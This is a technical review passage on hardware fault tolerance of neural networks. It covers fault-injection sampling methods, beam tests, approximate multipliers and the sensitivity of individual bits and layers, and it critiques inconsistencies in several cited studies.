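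The beam results also depended heavily on which outcome was counted. In every configuration, crashes and hangs were more frequent than silent errors. Error-correcting codes in the GPU's memories removed many of the harmless silent errors but hardly reduced the critical ones. This raised the critical share of silent errors in YOLOv1, an older detector, from 8% to 61%, which could make the protection look harmful if that share were the only measure.

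Simulation is especially poor at predicting crashes. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* compared simulated faults with beam experiments equivalent to more than 13 million years of natural exposure. Program-level simulators underestimated the crash rate by orders of magnitude, because most crashes began in parts of the GPU where these simulators can't inject faults.

Results are more encouraging for silent errors in processors. *A comparison of beam testing and fault injection to predict soft errors*, from the British neutron source ISIS, describes 176,000 injections into a simulation of a processor's internal components. Although each injection flipped only one bit, together they accurately predicted the rate of silent corruption in the beam. Single flips may therefore be a reasonable fault model as long as the simulation includes the component that the particle hits and follows the error from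 there.

Beam tests of dedicated neural network chips are rarer. *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports one that recorded 14,018 errors in a commercial chip. All but a few were changes in recognition accuracy or inference time, and some of these changes were improvements. The chip also sometimes hung or crashed. A value-level campaign could have reproduced the changes in accuracy, but it cannot show slower inference.

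Engineers can also inject faults into real hardware without a beam. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit depends on bits in a configuration memory, so flipping one of those bits changes the circuit itself. Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, flipped these bits in AMD's neural network accelerator while it ran fourteen networks. They report critical weaknesses that value-level injection had missed.

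### How many faults to inject

Most campaigns take their sample size from a formula that Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, introduced for integrated circuits:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here n is the number of faults to inject, N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the share of faults that are critical. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. Nobody knows p before the campaign, so researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

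For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, t² × p × (1 − p) is 3.8416 × 0.25, or 0.9604. Dividing by e², or 0.0001, gives a sample of 9,604 faults. For the 17 million faults of ResNet-20, the full formula gives 9,599. A network a thousand times larger would require only five more, because the size of the population hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. At 99% confidence, ResNet-20 requires 16,625.

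A margin of one point is almost as large as the share of critical faults itself, which was 1.16% in ResNet-20 and 1.11% in MobileNetV2 in the exhaustive campaigns. The actual margin is smaller than planned because p is far from 0.5. With 9,600 runs and a true share of 1.16%, it is about 0.2 points, which is small enough to estimate the overall share.

Sampling can miss catastrophic faults that are even rarer. Suppose one fault in 10,000 destroys the network's accuracy. A sample of 9,600 faults contains about one such fault on average, but 38% of samples contain none. An engineer who sees none can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 0.03%. ResNet-20 could still have more than 5,000 catastrophic faults.

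The formula also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a fault is critical. The uncertainty of an average accuracy loss depends on how widely the losses vary. If one fault in 1,000 lowers accuracy by 80 points and the others have no effect, the average loss is 0.08 points. With 9,600 runs, the margin of error is about 0.05 points, more than half of the average loss.

### Getting more from fewer faults

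Estimating p instead of assuming it is 0.5 can reduce the number of runs. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues inject a small batch of faults first and use the result to decide how many more to inject. In their ResNet-20 example, the first 670 faults gave an estimate of 1.32%, and another 206 brought the margin of error below one percentage point at 99% confidence, for a total of 876 faults instead of 16,625. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the method needed about 70,000 faults instead of 1.5 million.

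The final estimate in that example was 1.28%, based on about 11 critical faults. The margin was 0.98 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere between 0.3% and 2.3%. The calculation fails if the first batch contains no critical faults, because the formula then gives a margin of zero. When one fault in 1,000 is critical, about half of all first batches of 670 would contain none.

*TreeFI* (2026) reduces the number of fault-injection runs by taking into account the value that a fault corrupts. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7×10³⁸, but it turns 3 into almost zero. A sampling method based only on bit position treats these two faults as the same.

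For each layer and bit position, TreeFI divides the layer's values into ranges in which a flip has a similar numerical effect. It gives each range a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the size of that effect, and makes the number of injections in the range proportional to

W × √(r × (1 − r))

where W is the share of the layer's values that fall in the range. Common ranges and ranges with an uncertain outcome (r near 0.5) therefore get the most injections. To avoid distorting the final result, TreeFI multiplies the failure rate measured in each range by W and adds up the products. If 90% of values are in a range where no flip changes the prediction and 10% are in a range where 5% of flips do, the estimated failure rate is 0.5%.

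The TreeFI team tested the method on the activations of ResNet-8, a network small enough for them to inject all 9.4 million possible faults. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. The one-shot method that Ruospo and colleagues proposed in 2023, which estimates p separately for each bit position from the weights, needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. Both stayed within the one-point margin, and TreeFI was closer to the true rates for the most vulnerable layers and bits. The largest saving was a factor of 72, for a vision transformer, but that network is too large to check the estimates by injecting every possible fault.

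The saving depends on the risk score being roughly right, and TreeFI calculates that score without running the network. Of the 88 settings tested on ResNet-8, 28 missed the one-point margin for at least one layer and bit. The savings were also smaller for weights, at 6 to 18 times, because weights vary less than activations. TreeFI has so far been tested only on single bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers. It would probably save less in the 8-bit integers that many accelerators use, where a flip in a given position always changes the number by the same amount.

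### Faults that accumulate

Most of these campaigns restore the correct values after each fault, but bit flips accumulate on a small satellite that rarely reloads its network's weights. *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many flips a network can have before it makes a mistake.

SPINE runs three tiny networks, with 840 to 3,744 weights, on a real microcontroller and uses a debugger to change the weights in its memory. It flips one random bit in the weights of one layer and then runs the whole set of satellite images. If every prediction still matches the fault-free one, it flips another bit. When a prediction changes, it records the number of flips, reloads the correct weights and starts again, until it has collected 100 wrong predictions for that layer.

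The first layers usually failed soonest. Guimarães and colleagues also compared two ways of storing 4-bit weights. The microcontroller reads memory in 8-bit bytes, so a weight can either take a whole byte, leaving four bits unused, or be packed into one with another weight. Packed weights failed after fewer bit flips because every flip hit a bit in use, and the team concludes that packing severely degrades reliability.

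That conclusion holds for a given number of flips but not necessarily for a given time in orbit. Unpacked weights take up twice as much memory, so the same radiation causes twice as many flips. If the unused bits were harmless, the unpacked network would survive twice as many flips and last just as long as the packed one. The number of flips before failure also depends on the test set, because a larger set is more likely to include an image that the network barely classifies correctly. SPINE's counts are therefore best for comparing layers or storage layouts on the same images.

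### Mistakes and how they show in the data

Studies often make the mistake of sampling faults from the whole network and then reporting results for individual layers or bits, which may have received too few faults. When Ruospo and colleagues spread 16,625 faults across ResNet-20 in proportion to layer size, the first layer got 27. The worst-case margin for 27 faults at 99% confidence is about 25 percentage points, so that layer's result is almost meaningless. A margin of one percentage point in every layer requires 307,650 faults. The problem is easy to spot by repeating the campaign with new random faults, because the ranking of the small layers changes each time.

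Error bars come out far too narrow when engineers count every image as a separate trial. A campaign that tests 100 faults on 10,000 images produces a million predictions but samples only 100 faults. If 1% of faults are critical, more than a third of such campaigns will contain none. Engineers can catch this mistake by repeating the whole campaign several times and checking whether the results differ by much more than the error bars imply.

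An average can also hide a few runs with very high error. Reagen and colleagues tested 100 random fault patterns on a small convolutional LeNet at a bit error rate of 10⁻³. The mean classification error was 12.2%, but the median was 6.8%. Reporting both numbers, or plotting every run, shows this skew.

Accuracy that rises with faults may point to a wrong baseline. In Esposito and colleagues' results, one protected version of MobileNetV2 has an accuracy of 82.46% without faults and 84.12% with flipped weights. The same table also lists its fault-free accuracy as 72.80%, the same figure as for ResNet-18 with that protection. This looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect the unprotected networks compared above, but it weakens the paper's claim that the best protection changes with the injection level. The text also contradicts itself about which protection is best at which level.

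If an injector fails to restore a corrupted weight, faults accumulate across runs and the test no longer measures the effect of single faults. Accuracy then drifts downwards from run to run. Running the network again at the end of a campaign, without injecting new faults, takes very little compute and exposes the problem, because the result won't match the original accuracy.

Some differences between papers come only from how they count faults. Half of all stuck-at faults in stored weights have no effect because the bit already holds the stuck value, and the other half have the same effect as a bit flip. The critical share of 1.16% for stuck-at faults in ResNet-20 is therefore equivalent to 2.32% for bit flips, and comparing the two figures directly would suggest a twofold difference in tolerance that doesn't exist.

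## Measuring accuracy loss with approximate multipliers, with and without faults

An approximate multiplier gives the same wrong product every time it receives the same two numbers, so one pass over the test images is enough to measure the accuracy loss for a given network and circuit, with no random sample of faults. The pass is slow, however, because ordinary processors have no approximate multipliers and software has to simulate the circuit millions of times per image.

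### Emulation with a table of products

Two 8-bit numbers can form 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, few enough to compute every product in advance. *TFApprox* (Vaverka, Mrazek and colleagues, 2020) stores the products as 16-bit numbers in a 128-kilobyte table. To multiply, the program joins the bits of the two numbers into one address and reads the entry there. For 7 and 11, the address is 7 × 256 + 11 = 1,803. The entry at that address is 77 in the table for an exact multiplier and 75 in the table for the small circuit that Kulkarni and colleagues designed.

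The rest of the layer stays exact. The program quantizes each activation and weight with a scale s and a zero point z, the integer that stands for zero. An activation is then s₁(i − z₁) and a weight is s₂(j − z₂), where i and j are the stored integers. For a neuron with N inputs, the sum of products becomes

s₁s₂ × (Σ M(i, j) − z₂ Σ i − z₁ Σ j + N z₁ z₂)

where M(i, j) is the table entry. Only this entry contains any approximation. An activation of zero can still cause an error, because it enters the multiplier as z₁, which may not be 0.

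Reading a table is much slower than multiplying. On a GPU, a 62-layer ResNet took 1.3 seconds to process the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with exact arithmetic and 15.5 seconds with the table. On a CPU, the emulation took 3,796 seconds. *AdaPT* (2022) speeds up CPU emulation with vector instructions and parallel threads, and *TransAxx* (2024) extends the table method to vision transformers. Tables become impractical for wider numbers, since a 16-bit multiplier would need 4.3 billion entries. Above about 15 bits, *TransAxx* can instead run a program that describes the circuit, but this is even slower.

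Another option is to build the circuit. In *FAME*, Saha, Amirafshar and colleagues (2026) put 27 approximate multipliers on an FPGA, one at a time. ResNet-18 took 130 milliseconds per image with both exact and approximate multipliers, so running the 50,000 ImageNet test images takes under two hours per circuit. The main reported speed-up, 3.47 times, is over *AdaPT* running on a third-generation Intel i5. Emulating the multipliers with lookup tables on a small GPU board was faster, at 89 milliseconds per image, but drew almost nine times as much power as the FPGA.

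### EvoApprox8b and the 2020 ResNet study

Most studies of this kind take their circuits from EvoApprox8b, a public library released in 2017 with hundreds of 8-bit adders and multipliers. Mrazek, Sekanina and Vasicek extended it to 29,911 eight-bit multipliers, along with wider ones, in *Using Libraries of Approximate Circuits in Design of Hardware Accelerators of Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

An evolutionary search produces the circuits. It starts from an exact multiplier, encoded as a list of integers that give each logic gate's type and the source of its inputs. Each step changes a few of these integers at random and keeps the circuit that uses fewer hardware resources, provided its error stays within a set limit. A run of a million steps takes tens of minutes. Runs with different error limits produce circuits ranging from almost exact to very rough.

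For each of five measures of error, the team chose ten circuits that no other circuit beat on both power and error. Removing duplicates left 35. They tested each one in ResNet-8, a very small ResNet with seven convolutional layers, by changing one layer at a time and leaving the rest exact, without retraining. ResNet-8 classifies 83.42% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in floating point and 82.85% with exact 8-bit multiplication, which served as the baseline.

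The best trade-offs came from a layer in the third stage that does 28.2% of the multiplications. Using a circuit that halves the power in that layer would save 14% of all multiplier power, compared with only 1% in the first layer, which does 2.1% of the multiplications. A designer choosing which layer to approximate therefore needs to consider each layer's share of the multiplications as well as the accuracy loss.

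The team next used the same multiplier in every convolutional layer of eight ResNets. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of them. Power is for the multiplier alone, relative to an exact multiplier.

| Multiplier | Power | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-38 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 100% | 82.85 | 88.09 | 88.22 | 89.67 | 89.35 |
| cut to 7 bits | 75.4% | 48.64 | 72.32 | 78.11 | 79.83 | 64.32 |
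| NGR | 70.6% | 81.02 | 88.00 | 88.24 | 89.28 | 88.39 |
| PKY | 65.0% | 68.94 | 86.39 | 88.21 | 88.71 | 88.21 |
| DM1 | 49.9% | 62.13 | 84.94 | 86.44 | 86.86 | 84.04 |
| 12N4 | 36.3% | 19.30 | 22.52 | 26.01 | 26.02 | 15.56 |

The paper's text recommends ResNet-32 for halving multiplier power and gives its accuracy as 86.86%. The paper's results, however, list 86.86% for ResNet-38 and 86.44% for ResNet-32.

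The power column also makes deep networks look more efficient than they are, because it compares single multipliers and a deeper network does more multiplications. Vaverka and colleagues count 35 million multiplications per image for ResNet-14, 49 million for ResNet-20 and 91 million for ResNet-38. If the circuits are equally fast, ResNet-20 with the mildly approximate NGR circuit uses about as much multiplier energy as an exact ResNet-14 and is more accurate (88.00% against 85.81%). ResNet-38 with DM1, which halves the multiplier power, uses nearly as much energy as an exact ResNet-20 and is less accurate (86.86% against 88.09%).

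The size of a circuit's average error doesn't explain the differences between rows. DM1 and the multiplier cut to 7 bits have almost the same average absolute error (0.20% and 0.19% of the output range), but ResNet-50 lost 5 points of accuracy with DM1 and 25 with the 7-bit multiplier. The 7-bit multiplier drops the lowest bit of both inputs, which always makes the product too small or leaves it unchanged, so the errors add up.

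Even the ranking of the multipliers can depend on the network. Ahmadilivani, Barbareschi and colleagues (2023), in *Special Session*, tested 13 multipliers from the library on three small networks. LeNet-5 lost 0.8 points of accuracy with the multiplier L2J and 1.6 with KXF. ResNet-8 lost 75 points with L2J, which reduced its accuracy to chance, but only 8 with KXF.

### Mixing circuits and keeping layers exact

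A designer can also choose the multiplier separately for each layer. *ALWANN* (Mrazek, Vasicek and colleagues, 2019) automates this choice for chips that have fewer computing units than the network has layers, so that several layers share a circuit. *MAx-DNN* (2025) extends the method to individual filters and kernels within a layer. Choosing at a finer level makes it easier to protect sensitive parts of the network, but the chip needs several kinds of multiplier and a way to switch between them.

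ALWANN also adjusts the weights to suit the circuit, without retraining. A later version of this idea replaces each weight with the value that brings the approximate products closest to the correct ones over the possible activations. Suppose a multiplier ignores the two lowest bits of a weight. It treats 27 as 24, so the product is off by three times the activation. It handles 28 correctly, so storing 28 in place of 27 cuts the error to one times the activation. The replacements depend only on the circuit, so the designer can calculate them once and use them for any network.

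Many experiments keep the first and last layers exact, because this helps accuracy and, at least for the first layer, uses little extra energy. Such choices can distort comparisons between networks. In the experiments by Saha and colleagues, an ordinary processor computed the first and last layers exactly, along with the depthwise layers of MobileNetV2, which filter each channel separately and have no counterpart in ResNet-18. With the same type of approximate multiplier in the remaining layers, ResNet-18 lost 17.1 points of accuracy and MobileNetV2 only 4.2, but more kinds of layer were exact in MobileNetV2.

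### What retraining changes

Retraining can recover most of the lost accuracy. The direct way is to use the table of products during training so that the network adapts to the errors, but this multiplies an already long training time. Siddique and Hoque (2023), in *Exposing Reliability Degradation and Mitigation in Approximate DNNs under Permanent Faults*, cite an estimate of 89 days for a 50-layer network.

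Saha and colleagues avoid the table. For one of their circuits, 80 of the 256 possible weights give an exact product with any activation. They retrain the network with ordinary arithmetic while rounding each weight to the nearest of these values. Their software also requires the value 127, which the circuit doesn't multiply exactly, so they allow it in training and replace it with 120 before running the network. The accuracy loss fell from 17.1 to 0.6 points for ResNet-18 and from 4.2 to 2.3 points for MobileNetV2.

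After this retraining, the multipliers make no errors in the layers involved. The remaining accuracy loss comes from having fewer weight values and from rounding. This is why three different circuits with the same set of exact weights all gave ResNet-18 an accuracy of 69.19%. The result is useful to a chip designer, but it no longer measures how well the network tolerates wrong products.

Retraining also reverses the order of the two networks, so that ResNet-18 looks more fragile than MobileNetV2 before retraining but more robust after it. With a rougher group of circuits that leaves only 12 weight values, ResNet-18 lost about 4 points after retraining and MobileNetV2 lost 57. A single score for each network therefore can't predict both orders.

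### Permanent faults in approximate networks

Later papers often repeat that one permanent hardware fault can lower accuracy by 66% in a network with approximate multipliers, but by only 9% in an exact network. These figures come from *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators* (Siddique, Basu and Hoque, 2021) and describe a single, rather extreme case. The network was fully connected, used sigmoid activation functions, and classified small greyscale images of clothing. Its multiplier, KTY, was one of the least accurate in the study, and the fault held a high bit of the multiplier's output at 1 in the last layer.

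Siddique and colleagues measured both losses relative to the exact network without faults, so the 66% includes any loss from the approximation alone. Their text separates the effects of the approximation and the fault in some other cases, but not in this one. The table gives losses in percentage points, calculated from their results for a network that classifies handwritten digits, with one output bit held at 0 in the first layer.

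| Faulty bit | Multiplier | Loss from exact, fault-free network | Loss due to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| seventh | exact | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| seventh | KTY | 34.5 | 7.9 |
| tenth | exact | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| tenth | KX2 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| tenth | KTY | 78.5 | 51.9 |

With KTY, the fault did far more damage than in the exact network, even after subtracting the accuracy lost to approximation. With KX2, a more accurate circuit, the fault did about as much damage as in the exact network. In another case from the study, a high bit was held at 1 in the last layer. The total loss was about 30 points, but the fault caused only 3 of them. The 66% may therefore also be mostly approximation loss.

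The follow-up by Siddique and Hoque also covered convolutional networks, and its preprint reports different headline accuracy losses, 56% for an approximate network against 4% for an exact one. They simulated an array of 256 × 256 multiply-accumulate units and corrupted the top bit of the multiplier's output in some of them. With 8% of the units faulty, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 82% to 69% with exact multipliers and from 63% to 25% with fairly rough ones. In a fully connected network, by contrast, accuracy fell slightly less in the approximate version, from 90% to 52%, than in the exact one, from 96% to 52%.

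When 32% of the units were faulty, accuracy fell to about 8% in both kinds of network. The difference between them was clearer with a fault in the lowest bit, which lowered accuracy by 1 point in an exact AlexNet and by up to 15 points in approximate ones. But the paper reports 76% accuracy for the exact fully connected network with 16% of its units faulty, and only 52% with 8% faulty. Accuracy should not rise with more faults, so the individual figures may be unreliable.

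In *EPSILON*, Khalil and Hoque (2025) start from the 66% figure, which they credit to the 2023 paper, and propose a way to repair approximate networks while they run. Their networks have several exits, which are extra classifiers partway through that can output a prediction early if its confidence is high enough. If no exit reaches that confidence, the program compares each layer's weights with statistics recorded before deployment, such as their mean, spread and share of zeros. In a layer that looks abnormal, it replaces weights too far from the mean with the nearest typical value.

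The EPSILON experiments corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights at one of four places in the network, with bits stuck at 1. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a mildly approximate multiplier, the reported average accuracy was 80.05% with EPSILON and 61.23% without protection, although the twelve printed results for the unprotected network average 62.6%. EPSILON worked worst for faults in the first convolutional layer, where accuracy fell to 25.78% with half the weights corrupted.

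These results don't show whether approximation makes faults more harmful, because the printed table has no exact multiplier and no fault-free accuracy to compare with. The differences between multipliers are also more regular than separate measurements would usually be. In the unprotected MobileNet, changing from the KVP circuit to L2J lowers accuracy by exactly 2.60 points in nine of the twelve fault settings, although the accuracies range from 50% to 85%.

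### A multiplier that hides faults

Pappalardo, Piri and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reliable and Efficient hardware for Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*. They ran LeNet-5 on a simulated systolic array of 28 × 28 units and corrupted one bit of the weight entering a unit. They called a fault critical if it changed the top class or lowered the network's confidence in that class by more than 5%.

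| Weights and multiplier | Fault-free accuracy | Critical faults |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, exact | 99.07% | 23.24% |
| 8-bit, exact | 99.05% | 12.34% |
| 8-bit, 2PT | 99.08% | 12.30% |
| 8-bit, 2QH | 99.10% | 16.23% |
| 8-bit, 2R5 | 99.06% | 17.34% |
| 8-bit, 34P | 98.24% | 2.83% |
| 8-bit, 2TE | 9.80% | 68.76% |

The approximate circuits range from 2PT, the most accurate, to 2TE, the least accurate. Only 34P improved fault tolerance. It reduced critical faults eightfold compared with the 16-bit exact design, which is the paper's headline figure, but only about fourfold compared with the 8-bit exact design. Two of the other circuits made critical faults more common, and the last one ruined the network's accuracy even without faults.

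To find out why, the team varied the low bits of the weight and recorded how much each circuit's output changed. The output of 34P didn't change when only the three lowest bits did, so the multiplier masks faults in those bits. This explains why the share of masked faults rose from 65% to 74%. It explains the drop in critical faults less well, because faults in the lowest bits are normally the least dangerous. The circuit's response to the higher bits probably matters too.

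34P prevents about 9.5 critical outcomes per 100 faults, but it lowers fault-free accuracy by 0.8 points across all images. Even if each of those outcomes would have been a misclassification, roughly one inference in twelve would need to have a fault for 34P to prevent as many errors as it adds. Using it could make sense on a chip with a known permanent defect, but not as protection against rare particle strikes.

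### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ mainly in where the fault enters. Pappalardo and colleagues corrupted the multiplier's input, so an approximate circuit could block the error because it lacks some of the logic. Siddique and Hoque corrupted the output, to represent faults that the multiplier's own logic fails to mask. Under that fault model, an approximate circuit can't mask the fault and can only add its own errors.

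Those added errors reduce the network's margin, the correct class's lead over the runner-up. Suppose the lead is 10 units, approximation reduces it by 6, and a fault would reduce it by 5. Either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, but together they change it. This would explain why the fault did much more harm with KTY than with KX2, whose errors are small enough to leave most of the lead intact.

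Traiola and colleagues discuss both lines of work and call approximation and reliability "conflicting but not necessarily incompatible". They conclude that using fewer bits typically makes a fault's effect worse, although faster hardware completes more runs between failures. However, in their case study, which repeats the LeNet-5 results above, using fewer bits halved critical faults. The effect of precision appears to depend also on the number format and the position of the fault.

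Tolerance to approximation and tolerance to faults are different properties because the errors differ in frequency, size and sign. The DM1 multiplier from the ResNet study gives the wrong product for 98% of input pairs, but the error is never more than 0.89% of the output range. For a 16-bit product, the maximum error is about 580 and the average is about 130. A fault that flips the top bit of a product changes it by 32,768.

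The sign of the errors matters because a neuron adds up many products, 576 of them for a 3×3 filter over 64 channels. If each product has an error of 130 with the same sign, the total is off by about 75,000, more than twice the effect of the flipped bit. If the signs are random, most of the error cancels and about 3,000 remains, less than a tenth of the flipped bit's effect. A network can therefore tolerate a circuit whose errors cancel and still fail when one high bit flips. Another network might tolerate the flip, because a later layer limits large values, but lose accuracy when every neuron's output is slightly too low.

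With approximate multipliers and no pattern-based retraining, ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than MobileNetV2. In Esposito and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 also lost more than MobileNetV2 when bits flipped in the weights, but less when the faults were in the arithmetic units. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether tolerance of approximate multipliers predicts tolerance of faults, but they give no reason to substitute one measurement for the other.

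### Approximation errors as a stand-in for faults

Ahmadilivani and colleagues describe APPRAISER, a method that uses approximate arithmetic to imitate hardware faults. The engineer chooses a layer to treat as damaged and switches it to approximate multipliers, leaving the other layers exact. Approximate multipliers alone rarely change the higher bits enough, so a unit called the bit suppressor disturbs those bits. The resulting accuracy loss serves as an estimate of the loss from real faults. This saves time because the chip can process a whole batch of images without stopping to inject faults.

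The team tested the method on a small network with two convolutional layers that distinguishes people from cats and dogs. For comparison, they injected 1,000 random faults per image into the first layer, at a rate of 10% of bits.

| Source of errors in the first layer | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|
| injected faults | 16.73 points |
| approximate multiplier alone | 9.33 points |
| bit suppressor alone | 24.73 points |
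| both together | 18.33 points |

Only the combination came close to the results of fault injection. It also picked out nearly the same neurons for protection. At one threshold, fault injection marked 50 of 1,024 neurons as critical, and the combination marked those 50 and three others.

The method took 120 milliseconds instead of 650 seconds, which is 5,417 times faster. If the 650 seconds covers all 1,000 repetitions, most of the speed-up comes from running the test once instead of 1,000 times. A single run can't show how much the loss varies from one fault pattern to the next.

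The substitution is reasonable when the faults, like approximation errors, are numerous, spread over a whole layer and moderate in size. Faults in 10% of bits fit that description. Memory errors at rates such as 10⁻⁸ do not, because they flip only a handful of bits in ResNet-50. A permanent fault in a single multiplier also fits poorly, because it occurs in the same place each time and can produce errors far larger than those of any approximate circuit in normal use.

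Even for dense faults, an engineer first has to find a multiplier and a suppressor setting that reproduce the accuracy loss from real fault injections. The published match covers one layer of one small classifier. To compare architectures with this method, someone would need to show that the same setting ranks several networks in the same order as fault injection does.

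## Finding the bits and layers that matter most

Engineers find the bits and layers that matter most by corrupting one bit position or one layer at a time and measuring the accuracy loss. A network's overall accuracy loss isn't enough to identify them, because two networks could each lose five percentage points under the same faults, one because of a single fragile layer and the other because of small errors throughout. A score calculated from the network alone would have to capture these differences in sensitivity without the experiments.

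### How far one flip moves a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

The weight 0.1 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, so its stored exponent is 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 123 into 251, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²⁴. In an 8-bit integer format with a scale of 0.01, the same weight is the integer 10, or 00001010.

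| Format | Bit flipped | 0.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | highest fraction bit | 0.069 |
| 32-bit floating point | lowest exponent bit | 0.05 |
| 32-bit floating point | third-lowest exponent bit | 1.6 |
| 32-bit floating point | highest exponent bit | 3.4×10³⁷ |
| 32-bit floating point | sign | −0.1 |
| 8-bit integer | lowest | 0.11 |
| 8-bit integer | second highest | 0.74 |
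| 8-bit integer | highest (the sign) | −1.18 |

Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the value by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the lowest bit and squares with each higher bit, giving 4, 16, 256 and so on, up to about 3.4×10³⁸. Flipping a fraction bit changes the value by at most half. Nearly all the danger therefore comes from a few high exponent bits, and mainly from flips from 0 to 1, because flips from 1 to 0 make the number smaller. The exception is values between 1 and 2, whose exponent bits are all 1 except the highest. Flipping that bit gives eight ones, which is the code for infinity or "not a number".

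Flipping one bit changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, which is 1.28 here. But an "8-bit" network usually contains some wider numbers. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, tested a U-Net that assigns a class to every pixel of a driving scene. Its 8-bit version stored its biases as 32-bit integers, where flipping one high bit can change the value by a billion steps. Binarized networks are at the other extreme, with weights that are all +1 or −1. *MCEL* (2026) points out that bit position doesn't matter in these networks, because every flipped weight changes a neuron's count by the same amount.

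### The error's path to the output

Suppose the weight 0.1 multiplies an activation of 2 in a convolutional layer, and the neuron's other products and bias add up to 0.3. Batch normalization then subtracts a mean of 0.1 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.1. ReLU comes next, followed by max pooling over a window in which the largest other value is 6. (The other values stay correct if the corrupted weight meets an activation of zero at those positions.)

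| Stage | Correct | Integer, second-highest bit | Integer, sign bit | Floating point, highest exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight | 0.1 | 0.74 | −1.18 | 3.4×10³⁷ |
| neuron's total | 0.5 | 1.78 | −2.06 | 6.8×10³⁷ |
| after batch normalization | 4 | 16.8 | −21.6 | infinity |
| after ReLU | 4 | 16.8 | 0 | infinity |
| after max pooling | 6 | 16.8 | 6 | infinity |

Batch normalization doesn't correct the corrupted value because, during inference, it uses a mean and standard deviation saved from training. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.1 makes the error ten times larger. The floating-point value then exceeds 3.4×10³⁸, the largest number its format can hold, and becomes infinity.

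Faults in batch normalization itself can be worse. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that the trained scale factors in batch normalization were the most sensitive parameters in the 32-bit U-Net. Many of these factors lie between 1 and 2, where flipping the highest exponent bit turns the value into "not a number". This spreads through every later calculation and ruins the whole output.

ReLU limits downward errors more than upward ones. *From Arithmetic to Logic* proves that when the correct total is positive, an upward error of any size passes through unchanged, while a downward error can reduce the output by no more than the total itself. When the correct total is negative, ReLU also removes part of an upward error. The U-Net results are consistent with this. Layers with more positive biases had higher error rates, because ReLU removed most of the errors from negative ones.

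Max pooling has a similar bias, because it discards a value that has become too small if a neighbour is larger, but always passes on one that has become the largest in its window. Activation functions with an upper limit stop such outliers. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), the mean error rate after a bit flip was 4.21% for a U-Net with ReLU and 2.55% for one with the sigmoid function, whose output stays between 0 and 1.

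A residual connection gives the error a second path, around the block's layers. If the corrupted 16.8 enters a residual block, the shortcut carries the excess of 10.8 to the addition at the end, even if the layers inside the block mask it. The U-Net's shortcuts run from early layers to late ones, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues give this as one reason why flipped weights did more harm in its first half than in its second.

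In the last step, the network chooses a class for each pixel using only the order of the scores. The U-Net has six classes, each with a bias in the final layer. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a negative bias makes it hugely negative, so the network never chooses that class, and every pixel that belonged to it changes. The same flip in a positive bias makes the network assign every pixel to that class. From the share of pixels in each class, the team predicted that such a flip would change 37% of pixels on average, and fault injection gave 34%.

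A simpler description may be enough for approximate multipliers, whose errors are small but numerous. *An Architectural Error Metric for CNN-Oriented Approximate Multipliers* (2024) treats a layer's average output error as a fixed multiple of its average input error, plus the error added by the layer's own multipliers. The multiple comes from measurements on individual layers of VGG-16.

### Which bits are safe to leave unprotected

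*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study of bit position, covering 16 models, from image classifiers to language models and image generators. For each bit position, the researchers flipped that bit in every value of a chosen layer's output. They then counted how many of the lowest bits were safe, meaning that quality stayed within a set margin (one percentage point of accuracy for image classifiers).

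| Model | FP16 | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fraction bits in the format* | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| lowest result among the 16 models | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Llama-3 8B | 9 | 7 | 23 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 11 | 8 | 24 |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 has more exponent bits and fewer fraction bits. Image generators had the lowest results. The team concludes that 6, 4 or 15 bits in a chip's memory can go without error correction, depending on the format.

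Quality collapses quickly when errors hit bits above the safe ones. With 1% of values corrupted in FP16, flipping the second-lowest exponent bit, which changes a value by a factor of 4, raised the perplexity of Llama-3 8B (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 6.64 to 7.01. Flipping the third-lowest, which changes a value by a factor of 16, raised it to 98.6.

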